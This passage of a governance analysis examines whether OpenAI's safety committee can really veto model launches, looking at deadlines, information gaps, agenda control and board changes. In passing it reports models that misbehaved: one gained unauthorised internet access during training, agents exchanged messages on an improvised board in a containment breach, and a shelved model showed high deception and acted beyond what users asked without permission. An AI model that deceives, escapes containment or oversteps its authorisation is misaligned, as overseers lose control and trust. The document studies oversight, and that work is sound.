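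The SSC's role in these events is not publicly known, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation, but this doesn't show that the committee had a role before the harm occurred.

None of this suggests that OpenAI kept the model in-house to escape a veto, and a veto might not have prevented the attack. The staff closest to the model underestimated its capabilities. Part-time directors who relied on their assessment would probably have approved the test, though they might have asked whether anyone was monitoring it.

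The incident also shows a problem with the term "internal deployment". Kwon and Casper use it for systems that already do useful work inside a company, rather than systems still in development. A test of an experimental model arguably counts as development, so a committee with a veto over internal deployment as well as release might still have heard nothing about this test.

### OpenAI's reviews at each step

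On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published an account of its safeguards that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Moving a model from one stage to the next now requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards (日本時事新聞). In the research stage, the model works in an isolated environment. Once employees use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI treats the move from research to internal deployment as a major change in risk.

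Before a model moves to in-house use, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily monitors can follow what it does. Some of these tests replay employees' real coding sessions. The company also applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public, and monitors all staff use of its frontier models.

This improves on a rule that applies only at launch, because a model that OpenAI never intends to sell must now pass a review before staff can use it widely. But the reviews come at the end of a stage, and the Hugging Face test took place during research, before a model would reach the first review. Until then, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring. It wrote in September that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.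 In the same post, it called full safety cases (evidence-based arguments that the risk is acceptable) an "aspirational north star".

Management also remains in charge. The leadership-appointed Safety Advisory Group *may* check the decisions at each stage, and the SSC oversees them. If the SSC can only observe, the reviews are self-regulation, not a safety veto. The managers who decide whether staff may use a model are likely to want it for their own research. Safeguards also have a drawback for these managers, as The Next Web reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power a job needs.

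A company can still restrain its own use of its models. OpenAI paused staff access to its long-running model in the summer after it misbehaved. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. An eleven-day pause is expensive, and management was evidently willing to accept that expense for safety. In both cases, however, it acted after a model had misbehaved. A review has to stop a model before anything has gone wrong, when the evidence is weaker, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an example of a review doing so.

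Outsiders may soon know a little more. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI systems, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Better access would make it harder for management to pass a weak review unnoticed, but it would not by itself let anyone outside management stop the model.

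OpenAI has the technical means to enforce such a veto. Its research systems can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. Nothing OpenAI has published appears to give the SSC the right to issue that order.

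## Whether fixed launch dates make a veto too costly to use

A committee with a clear right to stop a launch still has to decide whether its safety concerns justify the disruption of a delay. Management largely determines how disruptive a delay would be, because it chooses when to announce a date and what to promise partners. If management makes these commitments before the review, the committee may approve a model it would otherwise have blocked.

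### How a launch date changes the decision

In an invented example, a company's model comes up for review in March. The safety committee estimates a 1.5 per cent chance that the model will help cause a disaster costing $30 billion, and thinks another month of work on the safeguards would reduce the chance to 1 per cent. The committee blocks the launch because the extra month would cut expected harm by $150 million (0.5 per cent of $30 billion) and cost the company only $50 million in delayed sales.

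Now suppose that in February, management announced a launch on 1 April and signed contracts that penalise the company if it is late. A month's delay still costs $50 million in delayed sales, but it also costs $180 million in penalties and $70 million in business lost to a rival. The total is $300 million, twice the harm that the delay would prevent, so the committee approves the launch.

Before the announcement, a month of work was worth the delay if it cut the chance of disaster by more than about 0.17 percentage points. Afterwards, it has to cut the chance by more than a full point. A contract also sets the penalty to the dollar, whereas the 1.5 per cent risk is a guess, and a committee member facing a $300 million bill may start to think the guess was too high.

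Most of the extra $250 million is a transfer to other companies rather than a loss to society, because partners receive the penalties and rivals gain the sales, although partners who have already hired staff or bought advertising do lose something. Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) should give these sums even less weight, because the California memorandum bars them from weighing shareholders' financial interests against the mission. If they followed that rule strictly, they would block the launch in both versions of the example. But a member could make a legitimate safety argument for keeping the date, namely that the rival has weaker safeguards, so losing customers to it would make the world less safe.

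### Late papers, meeting dates and silence

A close launch date limits what a committee can request without delaying the launch. If the papers arrive on Monday for a Thursday launch, the committee can ask for a missing table, but asking for a three-week laboratory study would amount to a veto. Members may hesitate to ask for the study, even though the request would be routine in a longer review.

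The timing of committee meetings can also affect the strength of a veto. Suppose the committee meets in the first week of March, June, September and December, and management launches a model on 28 May. If the company needs the committee's approval, it must call a special meeting or wait, which strengthens the veto. If the committee can only review decisions that management has already taken, it first discusses the model in June, after customers have been using it for a week. Management may have chosen May because the model was ready. Nobody appears to have documented an AI company timing a launch to miss a safety committee's meeting, but outsiders would struggle to notice this without seeing the committee's calendar.

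Whether a slow review hurts management or the reviewers depends on what happens if the reviewers don't respond. If their silence counts as approval after five days, management gains by sending the papers just before a holiday. Counting silence as refusal gives management a reason to send them early, because a slow review would then hold up the launch.

### What the Preparedness Framework says about time

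OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no minimum period for any review. The internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can "fast-track" a report, but only in the rare case that a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, so an urgent launch doesn't qualify. But leadership hardly needs the fast-track to meet a launch date, because it can decide without the SAG.

Under the framework, leadership's decision stands unless the board reverses it, so the launch goes ahead if the SSC doesn't respond in time. The California memorandum describes an approval right, which should mean that the launch can't go ahead without approval, though this depends on the unpublished contract.

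The framework also says that the SAG will try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This sensibly discourages advisers from asking for every test they can think of, but almost any further test is disruptive once the company has announced a launch date.

OpenAI has a good reason to want faster reviews. It says in its framework that it can now develop and deploy better models more often than ever. Every covered model therefore goes through automated tests, and the SAG can ask for slower "deep dives", such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies. Automation lets a committee see more evidence in the same number of days. The deep dives are harder to speed up, so they are probably the first to be cut back when the launch date is close.

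A rival's launch can affect OpenAI's safety requirements as well as its schedule. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. A model that failed the earlier requirements could then pass with no new work. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions would make it difficult to weaken the requirements quietly, but they don't include approval by the SSC.

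### GPT-4o's week of tests

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply the original version of its Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests started. One of the three said OpenAI had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and added, "We basically failed at the process."

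Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests but the timing had been "squeezed". He described weeks of preparation, including dry runs and bookings for human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team had also warned the SAG that it would have limited time to analyse the results. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" he said.

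OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work. These included the voice function, which OpenAI postponed until the autumn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI also promised to allow more time in future.

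The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a week was enough. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass, and nothing in the report suggests that a longer review would have found a serious danger. The party invitations put little pressure on anyone by themselves, because a company can cancel a party cheaply, but they suggest that the organisers didn't seriously expect the tests to stop the launch.

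The case also doesn't test a veto, because OpenAI's board formed the SSC only at the end of that month and the SAG could only advise. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He left before the GPT-4o tests, so he was presumably describing earlier projects, which makes the time pressure on those tests look less like an isolated incident.

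OpenAI also had a way to keep its launch date if the tests found anything alarming. In April, the preparedness representative and company leaders, including Mira Murati, agreed that the company would then launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A fallback like this makes a veto much less expensive. In the invented example, if the partners would accept an older version on 1 April, blocking the new version might cost $60 million instead of $300 million, and the committee would block it. OpenAI's plan still relied on a hurried week of tests to reveal any problem.

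### Launches that OpenAI has delayed

The best evidence that a veto can work despite a launch schedule is the testimony of SSC chair Zico Kolter that the committee had formally requested two delays and caused many others by asking for data. Because of this testimony, Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as compliant with the SSC's power to halt releases.

Kolter's evidence would be stronger if OpenAI revealed whether it had announced a date or signed contracts before any of these delays. If it had done neither, the committee was like the hypothetical committee before the February announcement, when it could block a launch with little disruption. The large number of informal delays is consistent with either an effective committee or a cautious one. Members can slow a launch by asking for data, without having to say that the model is unsafe, but management can end that kind of delay by supplying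 the data.

OpenAI's management has delayed models too. In 2025, Sam Altman confirmed that the company had indefinitely delayed a planned open-weight model over safety. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had unveiled a competing model, Kimi K2, hours earlier. OpenAI therefore accepted a delay even though a rival stood to gain from it.

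OpenAI had less to lose when it slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, because it had no public release date to miss. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the timing of the release was still unclear. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, DevDay, was due to open, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked. Jain told The Wall Street Journal that it would go ahead with a task without asking permission, and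 sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe (interview quoted in Reece, 2026, *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*).

OpenAI has not publicly said who made the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* says the company "has chosen not to release" the model. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) cites concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers and quotes Jain, but does not mention a committee. The SSC may have demanded the delay, approved it or only heard about it. Under the Preparedness Framework, management would normally make the decision. The episode shows that OpenAI can give up a planned launch for safety reasons, but not that a committee could force it to.

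Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models and that scrapping a model just before DevDay would hurt OpenAI. Jackson gave the company credit for doing so but thought governments should make such decisions, since rivals might be less careful.

Several circumstances made the October release easier to cancel. OpenAI doesn't seem to have promised the date to the public. A day before DevDay, AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) still described it as unclear whether a new version of Astra would be among the announcements. Reece, a software developer, noted that OpenAI had advertised more than 20 other launches for the event, and guessed that it had arranged the Journal interview to lower expectations. Customers could also keep using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had described that model at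 its launch as stronger than its predecessor at "staying within its authorized scope", so a successor that was worse at this would have been awkward to sell. OpenAI also planned to use the same base model for later versions, so cancelling the release didn't waste all its work.

Future launch delays may hurt AI companies more. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings and that their safety decisions might put them on different release schedules. Once a company has given investors a sales forecast that assumes a launch in a particular quarter, the forecast works much like a public launch date.

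### Remedies and their costs

A minimum review period would give the committee time to ask questions that take more than a few days to answer. OpenAI already accepts fixed notice for some decisions. Its nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in who controls the business. Delaying the invented launch by a full 21 days would cost $35 million. On the same figures, blocking a faulty model is worth $100 million ($150 million of harm avoided, less $50 million for the delay). The review would therefore pay for itself only if, in more than about one launch in three, it caught a fault that a hurried review would miss. That is a demanding standard for a minor update, but for a fault that would cause $1 billion of harm, one launch in 27 would be enough. The company can reduce the cost by preparing servers and translations during the review. Urgent safety fixes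 would need an exemption, or the rule would keep a dangerous version in use for three extra weeks.

Banning the announcement of launch dates before approval would stop management from using publicity to make a veto harder. But customers would have less time to plan, and the company would have to organise events without knowing whether its main product would be ready. Private deadlines would also remain. The GPT-4o testers were under pressure from a date OpenAI's leaders had set, whether or not the public knew it. Some internal date is useful, because engineers, support staff and testers have to coordinate their work, and testing can otherwise continue indefinitely.

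In the invented example, banning the announcement would save the $70 million in lost customers but leave the $180 million in penalties. A month's delay would still cost $230 million, so the committee would still approve the launch. Making the contracts conditional on the committee's approval would work better, because it would remove the penalties. The delay would then cost $120 million even after a public announcement, which is less than the harm it prevents, so the committee would block the launch. Partners would want something in return for taking on this risk. If they expect a 10 per cent chance of a delay that would have earned them $180 million in penalties, they might ask for about $18 million in better terms. A partner with its own launch to protect might refuse altogether.

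If the committee's silence counted as refusal, management couldn't get a launch through by sending papers late. But a harmless update might wait two weeks because two directors were ill, and the committee could block a model it disliked without giving a reason. The company could reduce both problems by appointing substitute members and requiring the committee to answer within, say, 30 days of receiving complete papers. If the committee missed that deadline, the model would stay blocked until the full board decided. The board could still approve the launch, but that would be an override, with named directors responsible for it.

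## Whether a committee can veto what it is not told about

Even with a clear right to refuse and plenty of time, a committee can only act on what it knows. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and argued that real authority depends on information. A boss can always overrule her subordinate, but if he knows much more than she does and their aims don't conflict too badly, she will approve his proposal because her own choice would probably be worse.

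A safety committee that can veto any release may still approve most unsafe models if it relies on management to tell it which are safe. Suppose 10 of a company's next 100 models are unsafe, and management recommends releasing all 100. If the committee has the time and skill to check only one in five itself and approves the rest on management's word, it will stop about two of the ten unsafe models. If it could check seven in ten, it would stop about seven, with the same formal authority.

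These figures assume that the committee chooses models at random and judges each one correctly. If management chooses the 20 models instead, it can pick only safe ones, and the committee will stop no unsafe models. Honest managers also make a large difference. If they hold back six of the unsafe models themselves, a committee that checks one in five will let through about three of the other four. The more capable committee lets through roughly as many when management recommends everything.

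The committee could instead refuse every model it hasn't checked. With 20 checks, it would stop all ten unsafe models but also 72 safe ones, and few companies would put up with that for long.

A less drastic option is to refuse each model only until management provides evidence that it is safe. Aghion and Tirole mention a version of this in a footnote, where a boss who can't tell good projects from harmful ones can still withhold approval until her subordinate rules out the harmful ones. This works only with what they call hard information, which she can verify. An assurance that "the tests went well" is soft information, and amounts to a recommendation. Kolter's testimony that the SSC's requests for data held up many models suggests that his committee uses this method, but the committee has to know what to ask for.

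A veto can also give managers a reason to say less. Suppose a launch is worth $100 million to a manager. If the committee knows nothing, he has a 90 per cent chance of getting his way, worth $90 million on average. If it knows everything, it will choose a more cautious launch worth $60 million to him. Informing the committee therefore costs him $30 million. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager who could decide alone would have no such reason for secrecy, because the committee could advise him but not overrule him. The problem shrinks as the manager's and the committee's interests converge.

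### What OpenAI's board heard about GPT-4

In December 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved a number of features in the forthcoming GPT-4, according to Farrow and Marantz's investigation in The New Yorker. Toner asked for the documents. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes Farrow as writing that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, reports that Altman said the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one.

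The two accounts are consistent, though both may come from Toner. Neither shows that OpenAI released the other features without approval, so they are evidence of what the directors heard, not of any harm. Altman may have confused a pending approval with a finished one, but directors who took his word would still have believed in two approvals that didn't exist.

Toner found the error because the approvals were on record and she asked to see them. She couldn't have found out about Microsoft's test in India this way, because Altman hadn't mentioned it and she had no claim to check.

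Toner later said this was a wider problem. In her 2024 podcast interview, she alleged that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. According to Fortune (2024), she said this made it practically impossible for directors to know how well the processes worked or what needed to change, and that Altman could always produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation" when the board raised a concern. Some of those explanations may have been true. A director who hears one at a time has little reason to reject it, and the four who dismissed Altman said they lost confidence in him only after years of this.

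After the 2023 crisis, the host of a podcast by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours observed that nearly everyone involved denied it was about a specific safety disagreement. That is consistent with Toner's account, since a board can lose trust in its chief executive without disagreeing with him about any particular model. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed.

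### Murati and the legal exemption

In a video deposition played to the jury in Musk's lawsuit on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*.

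Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel. She testified that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). She said she then sent the model to the DSB for review.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Schizer replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (Piedmont Exedra). His point about boards is sound, because a safe result after a skipped review may just be luck. But Murati's sworn account contradicts Molo's assumption, and the judge had told the jury that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts (KTVU).

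On Murati's account, the DSB did review the model, so any attempt to bypass it failed. Altman may have misunderstood Kwon, or repeated a provisional legal view as a final one. It would have been reasonable to ask whether an updated version of GPT-4 needed a full review. Murati noticed the discrepancy because she was senior enough to hear the claim and could easily check it with Kwon. A part-time director would probably have heard nothing, or only that the legal team had cleared the model.

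Murati now runs her own AI company, so she may benefit if people trust OpenAI less. But she told the court that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). That makes it harder to treat her testimony as part of a campaign against him. Other critics also have mixed records. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the New Yorker drew on memos by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and by Amodei, both of whom have since founded AI companies. Sutskever confirmed in court that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", but he had also signed the letter calling for Altman's return, which he said he did to keep OpenAI from being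 destroyed.

### Altman's answer and the verdict

Altman denied being dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He accepted that trust between him and the board had broken down, but put this down to misunderstandings and said he "was not trying to deceive the Board" (KTVU). Neither of these general answers explains what he told Murati about the legal department.

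OpenAI described Musk's lawsuit as sour grapes and an attempt to help his own AI company. It also called Kolter as a witness, and he said it had not been his experience that OpenAI put profit ahead of safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, after these events, so he could speak only about the company's later conduct.

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal.

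Because the verdict rested on the time limit, the court didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors, or whether GPT-4 Turbo had needed a DSB review. OpenAI won, but the verdict doesn't clear Altman of these allegations, and it provides almost no evidence about OpenAI's safety reviews.

### Who sets the committee's agenda

The GPT-4 Turbo dispute was about whether a question would reach the safety board. Agenda control is the power to decide which questions a body considers, in what form and when. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate chooses which of his findings to report to his boss. A manager can therefore influence a decision without saying anything false.

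This power comes partly from deciding what counts as the committee's business. If the leaders who brief the SSC on "major" releases also decide which releases are major, they can keep a release from the committee by classing it as minor. They may do so honestly, for example because an update scores only slightly better than the old model on most tests. The committee could keep some control by asking for a one-line entry on every release, including those management considers minor, and choosing which to review.

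Whoever writes the options also has power over the committee's decision. Suppose a model is safe except for a feature that lets it run laboratory equipment. The committee would prefer to launch without that feature, but it would rather launch the complete model than cancel. If management offers only a full launch or cancellation, the committee will choose the full launch. It will have approved a launch it would have rejected if it had seen all three options, even though nobody hid the feature or its risks.

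At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group does much of the work of turning hundreds of pages of results into a few options for directors. Directors need this help, but leadership appoints the group's members, so the options may already reflect what leadership would accept.

A committee also needs to be able to meet when it wants to. If only the chief executive can call a meeting, a member who hears a worrying rumour may have to wait for the next scheduled meeting to raise it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly who can call an SSC meeting, or whether a single member can add an item to the agenda.

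Agenda control matters even more when a committee can only review decisions after they are made. Aghion and Tirole describe a case where a subordinate starts a project without approval and the boss can stop it later, but only at some loss. She will then intervene only if the project is bad enough to justify that loss, so moderately bad projects survive. Under the Preparedness Framework, management decides and the board may reverse the decision. A director would therefore have to learn of a problem and also think it serious enough to withdraw a product that people are already using.

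### What the SSC can find out for itself

The SSC's formal powers are narrower than those of OpenAI's board in 2022, which controlled the whole company and could dismiss the chief executive. They are still considerable, and include the approval right and the chair's access to the board meetings and papers of the public benefit corporation (PBC). Kolter is also an AI safety researcher, so he can understand technical results that many directors couldn't.

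The committee's members are all part-time directors. Aghion and Tirole list overload as one of the main reasons a boss loses real authority, since she has too little time to investigate each decision. They add that a boss gains less from intervening when several owners share the benefits. Similarly, each committee member could leave the appendix unread, assuming that another has read it.

Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (KTVU). They report to company managers, who decide what goes to the committee. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has dedicated staff of its own. OpenAI's nonprofit did not make its first full-time hires until March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring.

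The Support and Services Agreement, under which the PBC must supply the nonprofit with people and resources at no cost, isn't public. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point and has asked it to publish specific figures for the SSC's funding, personnel and access to OpenAI's technology. The coalition relies mostly on the absence of announcements, so the committee may be borrowing OpenAI engineers or paying consultants without saying so publicly.

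Testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gives some support to the coalition's view. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he said the PBC does AI research "and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Because the question was about research, he may not have been thinking of the SSC. But the committee can't judge the PBC's safety work independently if the PBC is its only source of expertise.

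The Hugging Face breach shows that management may itself lack the information. In May, a team noticed odd behaviour, which was agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board. The team missed its significance, so nobody could have given the committee a correct explanation. The team could still have reported what it saw. One employee later said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" (Not For Private Gain).

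### Direct access, independent experts and signatures

The committee could ask for read-only access to the system that records test results, so that it sees failed and abandoned tests as well as those in management's report. It should also be able to speak to testers without their managers present. At OpenAI in 2022, a director had to ask for documents about particular features. With standing access, a member of the committee's staff could have checked Altman's statement against the approval records the same day.

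Access is of little use to the committee unless it has people with time to review what they can see. In the earlier example, if spending $10 million on experts let the committee check 70 of the 100 models instead of 20, it would stop five more unsafe models at a cost of $2 million each. The experts should work for the nonprofit, because engineers on loan from the PBC would be checking the work of colleagues and managers they expect to return to. The nonprofit can afford to hire them, since its stake in the PBC is worth close to $200 billion. The memorandum sets a precedent for outside help by entitling the California Attorney General to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

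The committee's experts can't repeat every test, but they can repeat a random sample. Suppose management reports 50 tests and the experts rerun five. If ten of the 50 results are wrong, the experts have about a 69 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If only one is wrong, the chance is 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore likely to expose generally careless work but will usually miss a single altered result. It can't reveal a test that management left off the list, so the experts also need access to the original records.

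Managers could reasonably object that this turns the committee into a second management. Testers might write more guardedly if directors can read every note, and a director might mistake a broken test for a dangerous model. Aghion and Tirole's model supports part of this objection. The more often a boss intervenes, the less effort her subordinate puts into finding things out, because she may overrule him anyway. A product team might likewise run fewer optional tests if the results can only delay its launch. The economists contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing and closer monitoring improves behaviour. A committee could therefore specify a minimum set of tests, so that skipping one would be a clear breach and the team couldn't avoid bad news by not looking for it.

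A signed attestation takes less work. Before each review, a named executive would state in writing that the file lists every safety test the company has run on the model and omits no result that could reasonably change the committee's decision. The executive would attach the record of each approval the company claims to have. If the company says that a model is exempt from review, the general counsel would sign the legal opinion and send it directly to the committee. This would have revealed that Altman's and Kwon's accounts differed without Murati having to compare them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether its executives sign anything like this for the SSC.

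A signature makes clear who is responsible for a statement, even if it doesn't make the statement true, and an executive who has to sign may first ask the testers whether anything is missing. The attestation would need penalties for false statements, or it would soon become a formality. Even then, it would leave out anything the signer didn't know or considered unimportant. The OpenAI staff who advised in June 2026 that the cyber test could continue might have signed in good faith that there was nothing significant to report. The company should therefore have to list every unexplained incident during testing, including those that staff consider harmless, and let the committee's experts decide which ones to pursue.

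## Whether changing the committee is a way round its veto

A well-informed committee can still lose its veto if its membership changes. The obvious method is to replace the members who refuse, but empty seats can have the same effect. Suppose a five-seat committee decides by a majority of those present, and at least three members must take part for a vote to count. A launch fails by three votes to two. Two of the three opponents then resign in protest, and the board leaves their seats empty. The three remaining members are still enough for a valid vote, and approve the launch by two votes to one.

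A board can also keep the same members but limit what they can do. For example, it might move "updates to existing models" from the committee's remit to management's, or break up the team that tests models for the committee. Alternatively, it might fill the seats with people who are also responsible for the company's profits.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board (O'Brien, 2023). By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories wanted the directors who were still holding out to reinstate Altman and resign. The Associated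 Press could not confirm every signature (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

The employees could have moved to Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had offered to create an AI project for Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and anyone who left with them (California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*). The letter also alleged that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That view was defensible, because the nonprofit's duties were to humanity and not to the company's survival, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and shares were at stake.

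Altman was back within five days. Capital Brief's *OpenAI names new initial board with Sam Altman as CEO* reported that Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat. Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* contains messages to staff in which Altman and Taylor presented the outcome as an agreed solution, and Altman thanked D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley for working towards it.

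No higher authority overruled the dismissal, and the nonprofit kept its legal power to dismiss a chief executive. But the directors who had used that power negotiated their own departure, and later board members knew this.

According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. On this account, much of the blame lies with how the directors acted, and a better-prepared board might have survived. The lack of preparation is harder to excuse because Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

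Two of the new directors, Taylor and Summers, oversaw that review. OpenAI did not publish the full report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). The published summary says the old board's public statement accurately gave its reasons, so it isn't a whitewash, but outsiders can't check what it leaves out.

Microsoft's role is also disputed. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Elon Musk, said Nadella had been "instrumental" in Altman's return and in choosing the new board. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft had been trying to stabilise OpenAI (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Even if Nadella's account is accurate, his job offer made the employees' threat much more credible.

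### Google's council and Axon's board

Two advisory bodies at other companies also broke up publicly. Neither had a veto, so their breakups are better evidence of what resignation can achieve than of how vetoes fail.

In March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. One of them, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. More than 2,000 employees petitioned to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. Google said the council could not work as intended in the current environment and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

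Acquisti's withdrawal seems to have achieved little by itself, since Google acted only after the staff petition. There is also no sign that Google abolished the council to escape unwelcome advice, because the council had not yet given any. But Google could abolish it with a short statement, and a veto would not protect a body that management can dissolve at will.

In 2019 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, advised against putting facial recognition on the cameras, and the company agreed. In the spring of 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to put such drones in schools.

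Axon paused the project on 5 June, and nine of the board's twelve members announced their resignations the next day. Smith said he had wanted to start a public discussion and regretted that the members had left before having it. The pause came so close to the resignations and a public outcry that nobody can say how much each influenced Axon's decision, though the prospect of losing most of its ethics board probably made the plan less attractive. By resigning, the nine also gave up any say in what Axon did with the project afterwards.

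Resigning from a committee with a veto means giving up a vote that might have stopped the launch, whereas an adviser who resigns gives up little because the company was free to ignore the advice. A committee member who opposes the launch should usually vote no first and resign, if at all, only once the company has accepted the refusal.

### The teams behind the committee

A company can weaken a committee without changing its members if it dissolves the teams whose work the committee relies on. OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to study how to control AI systems more capable than people, and broke it up in May 2024 after its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research.

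Later that year, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Rosie Campbell, a team member, testified that members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left. She said OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

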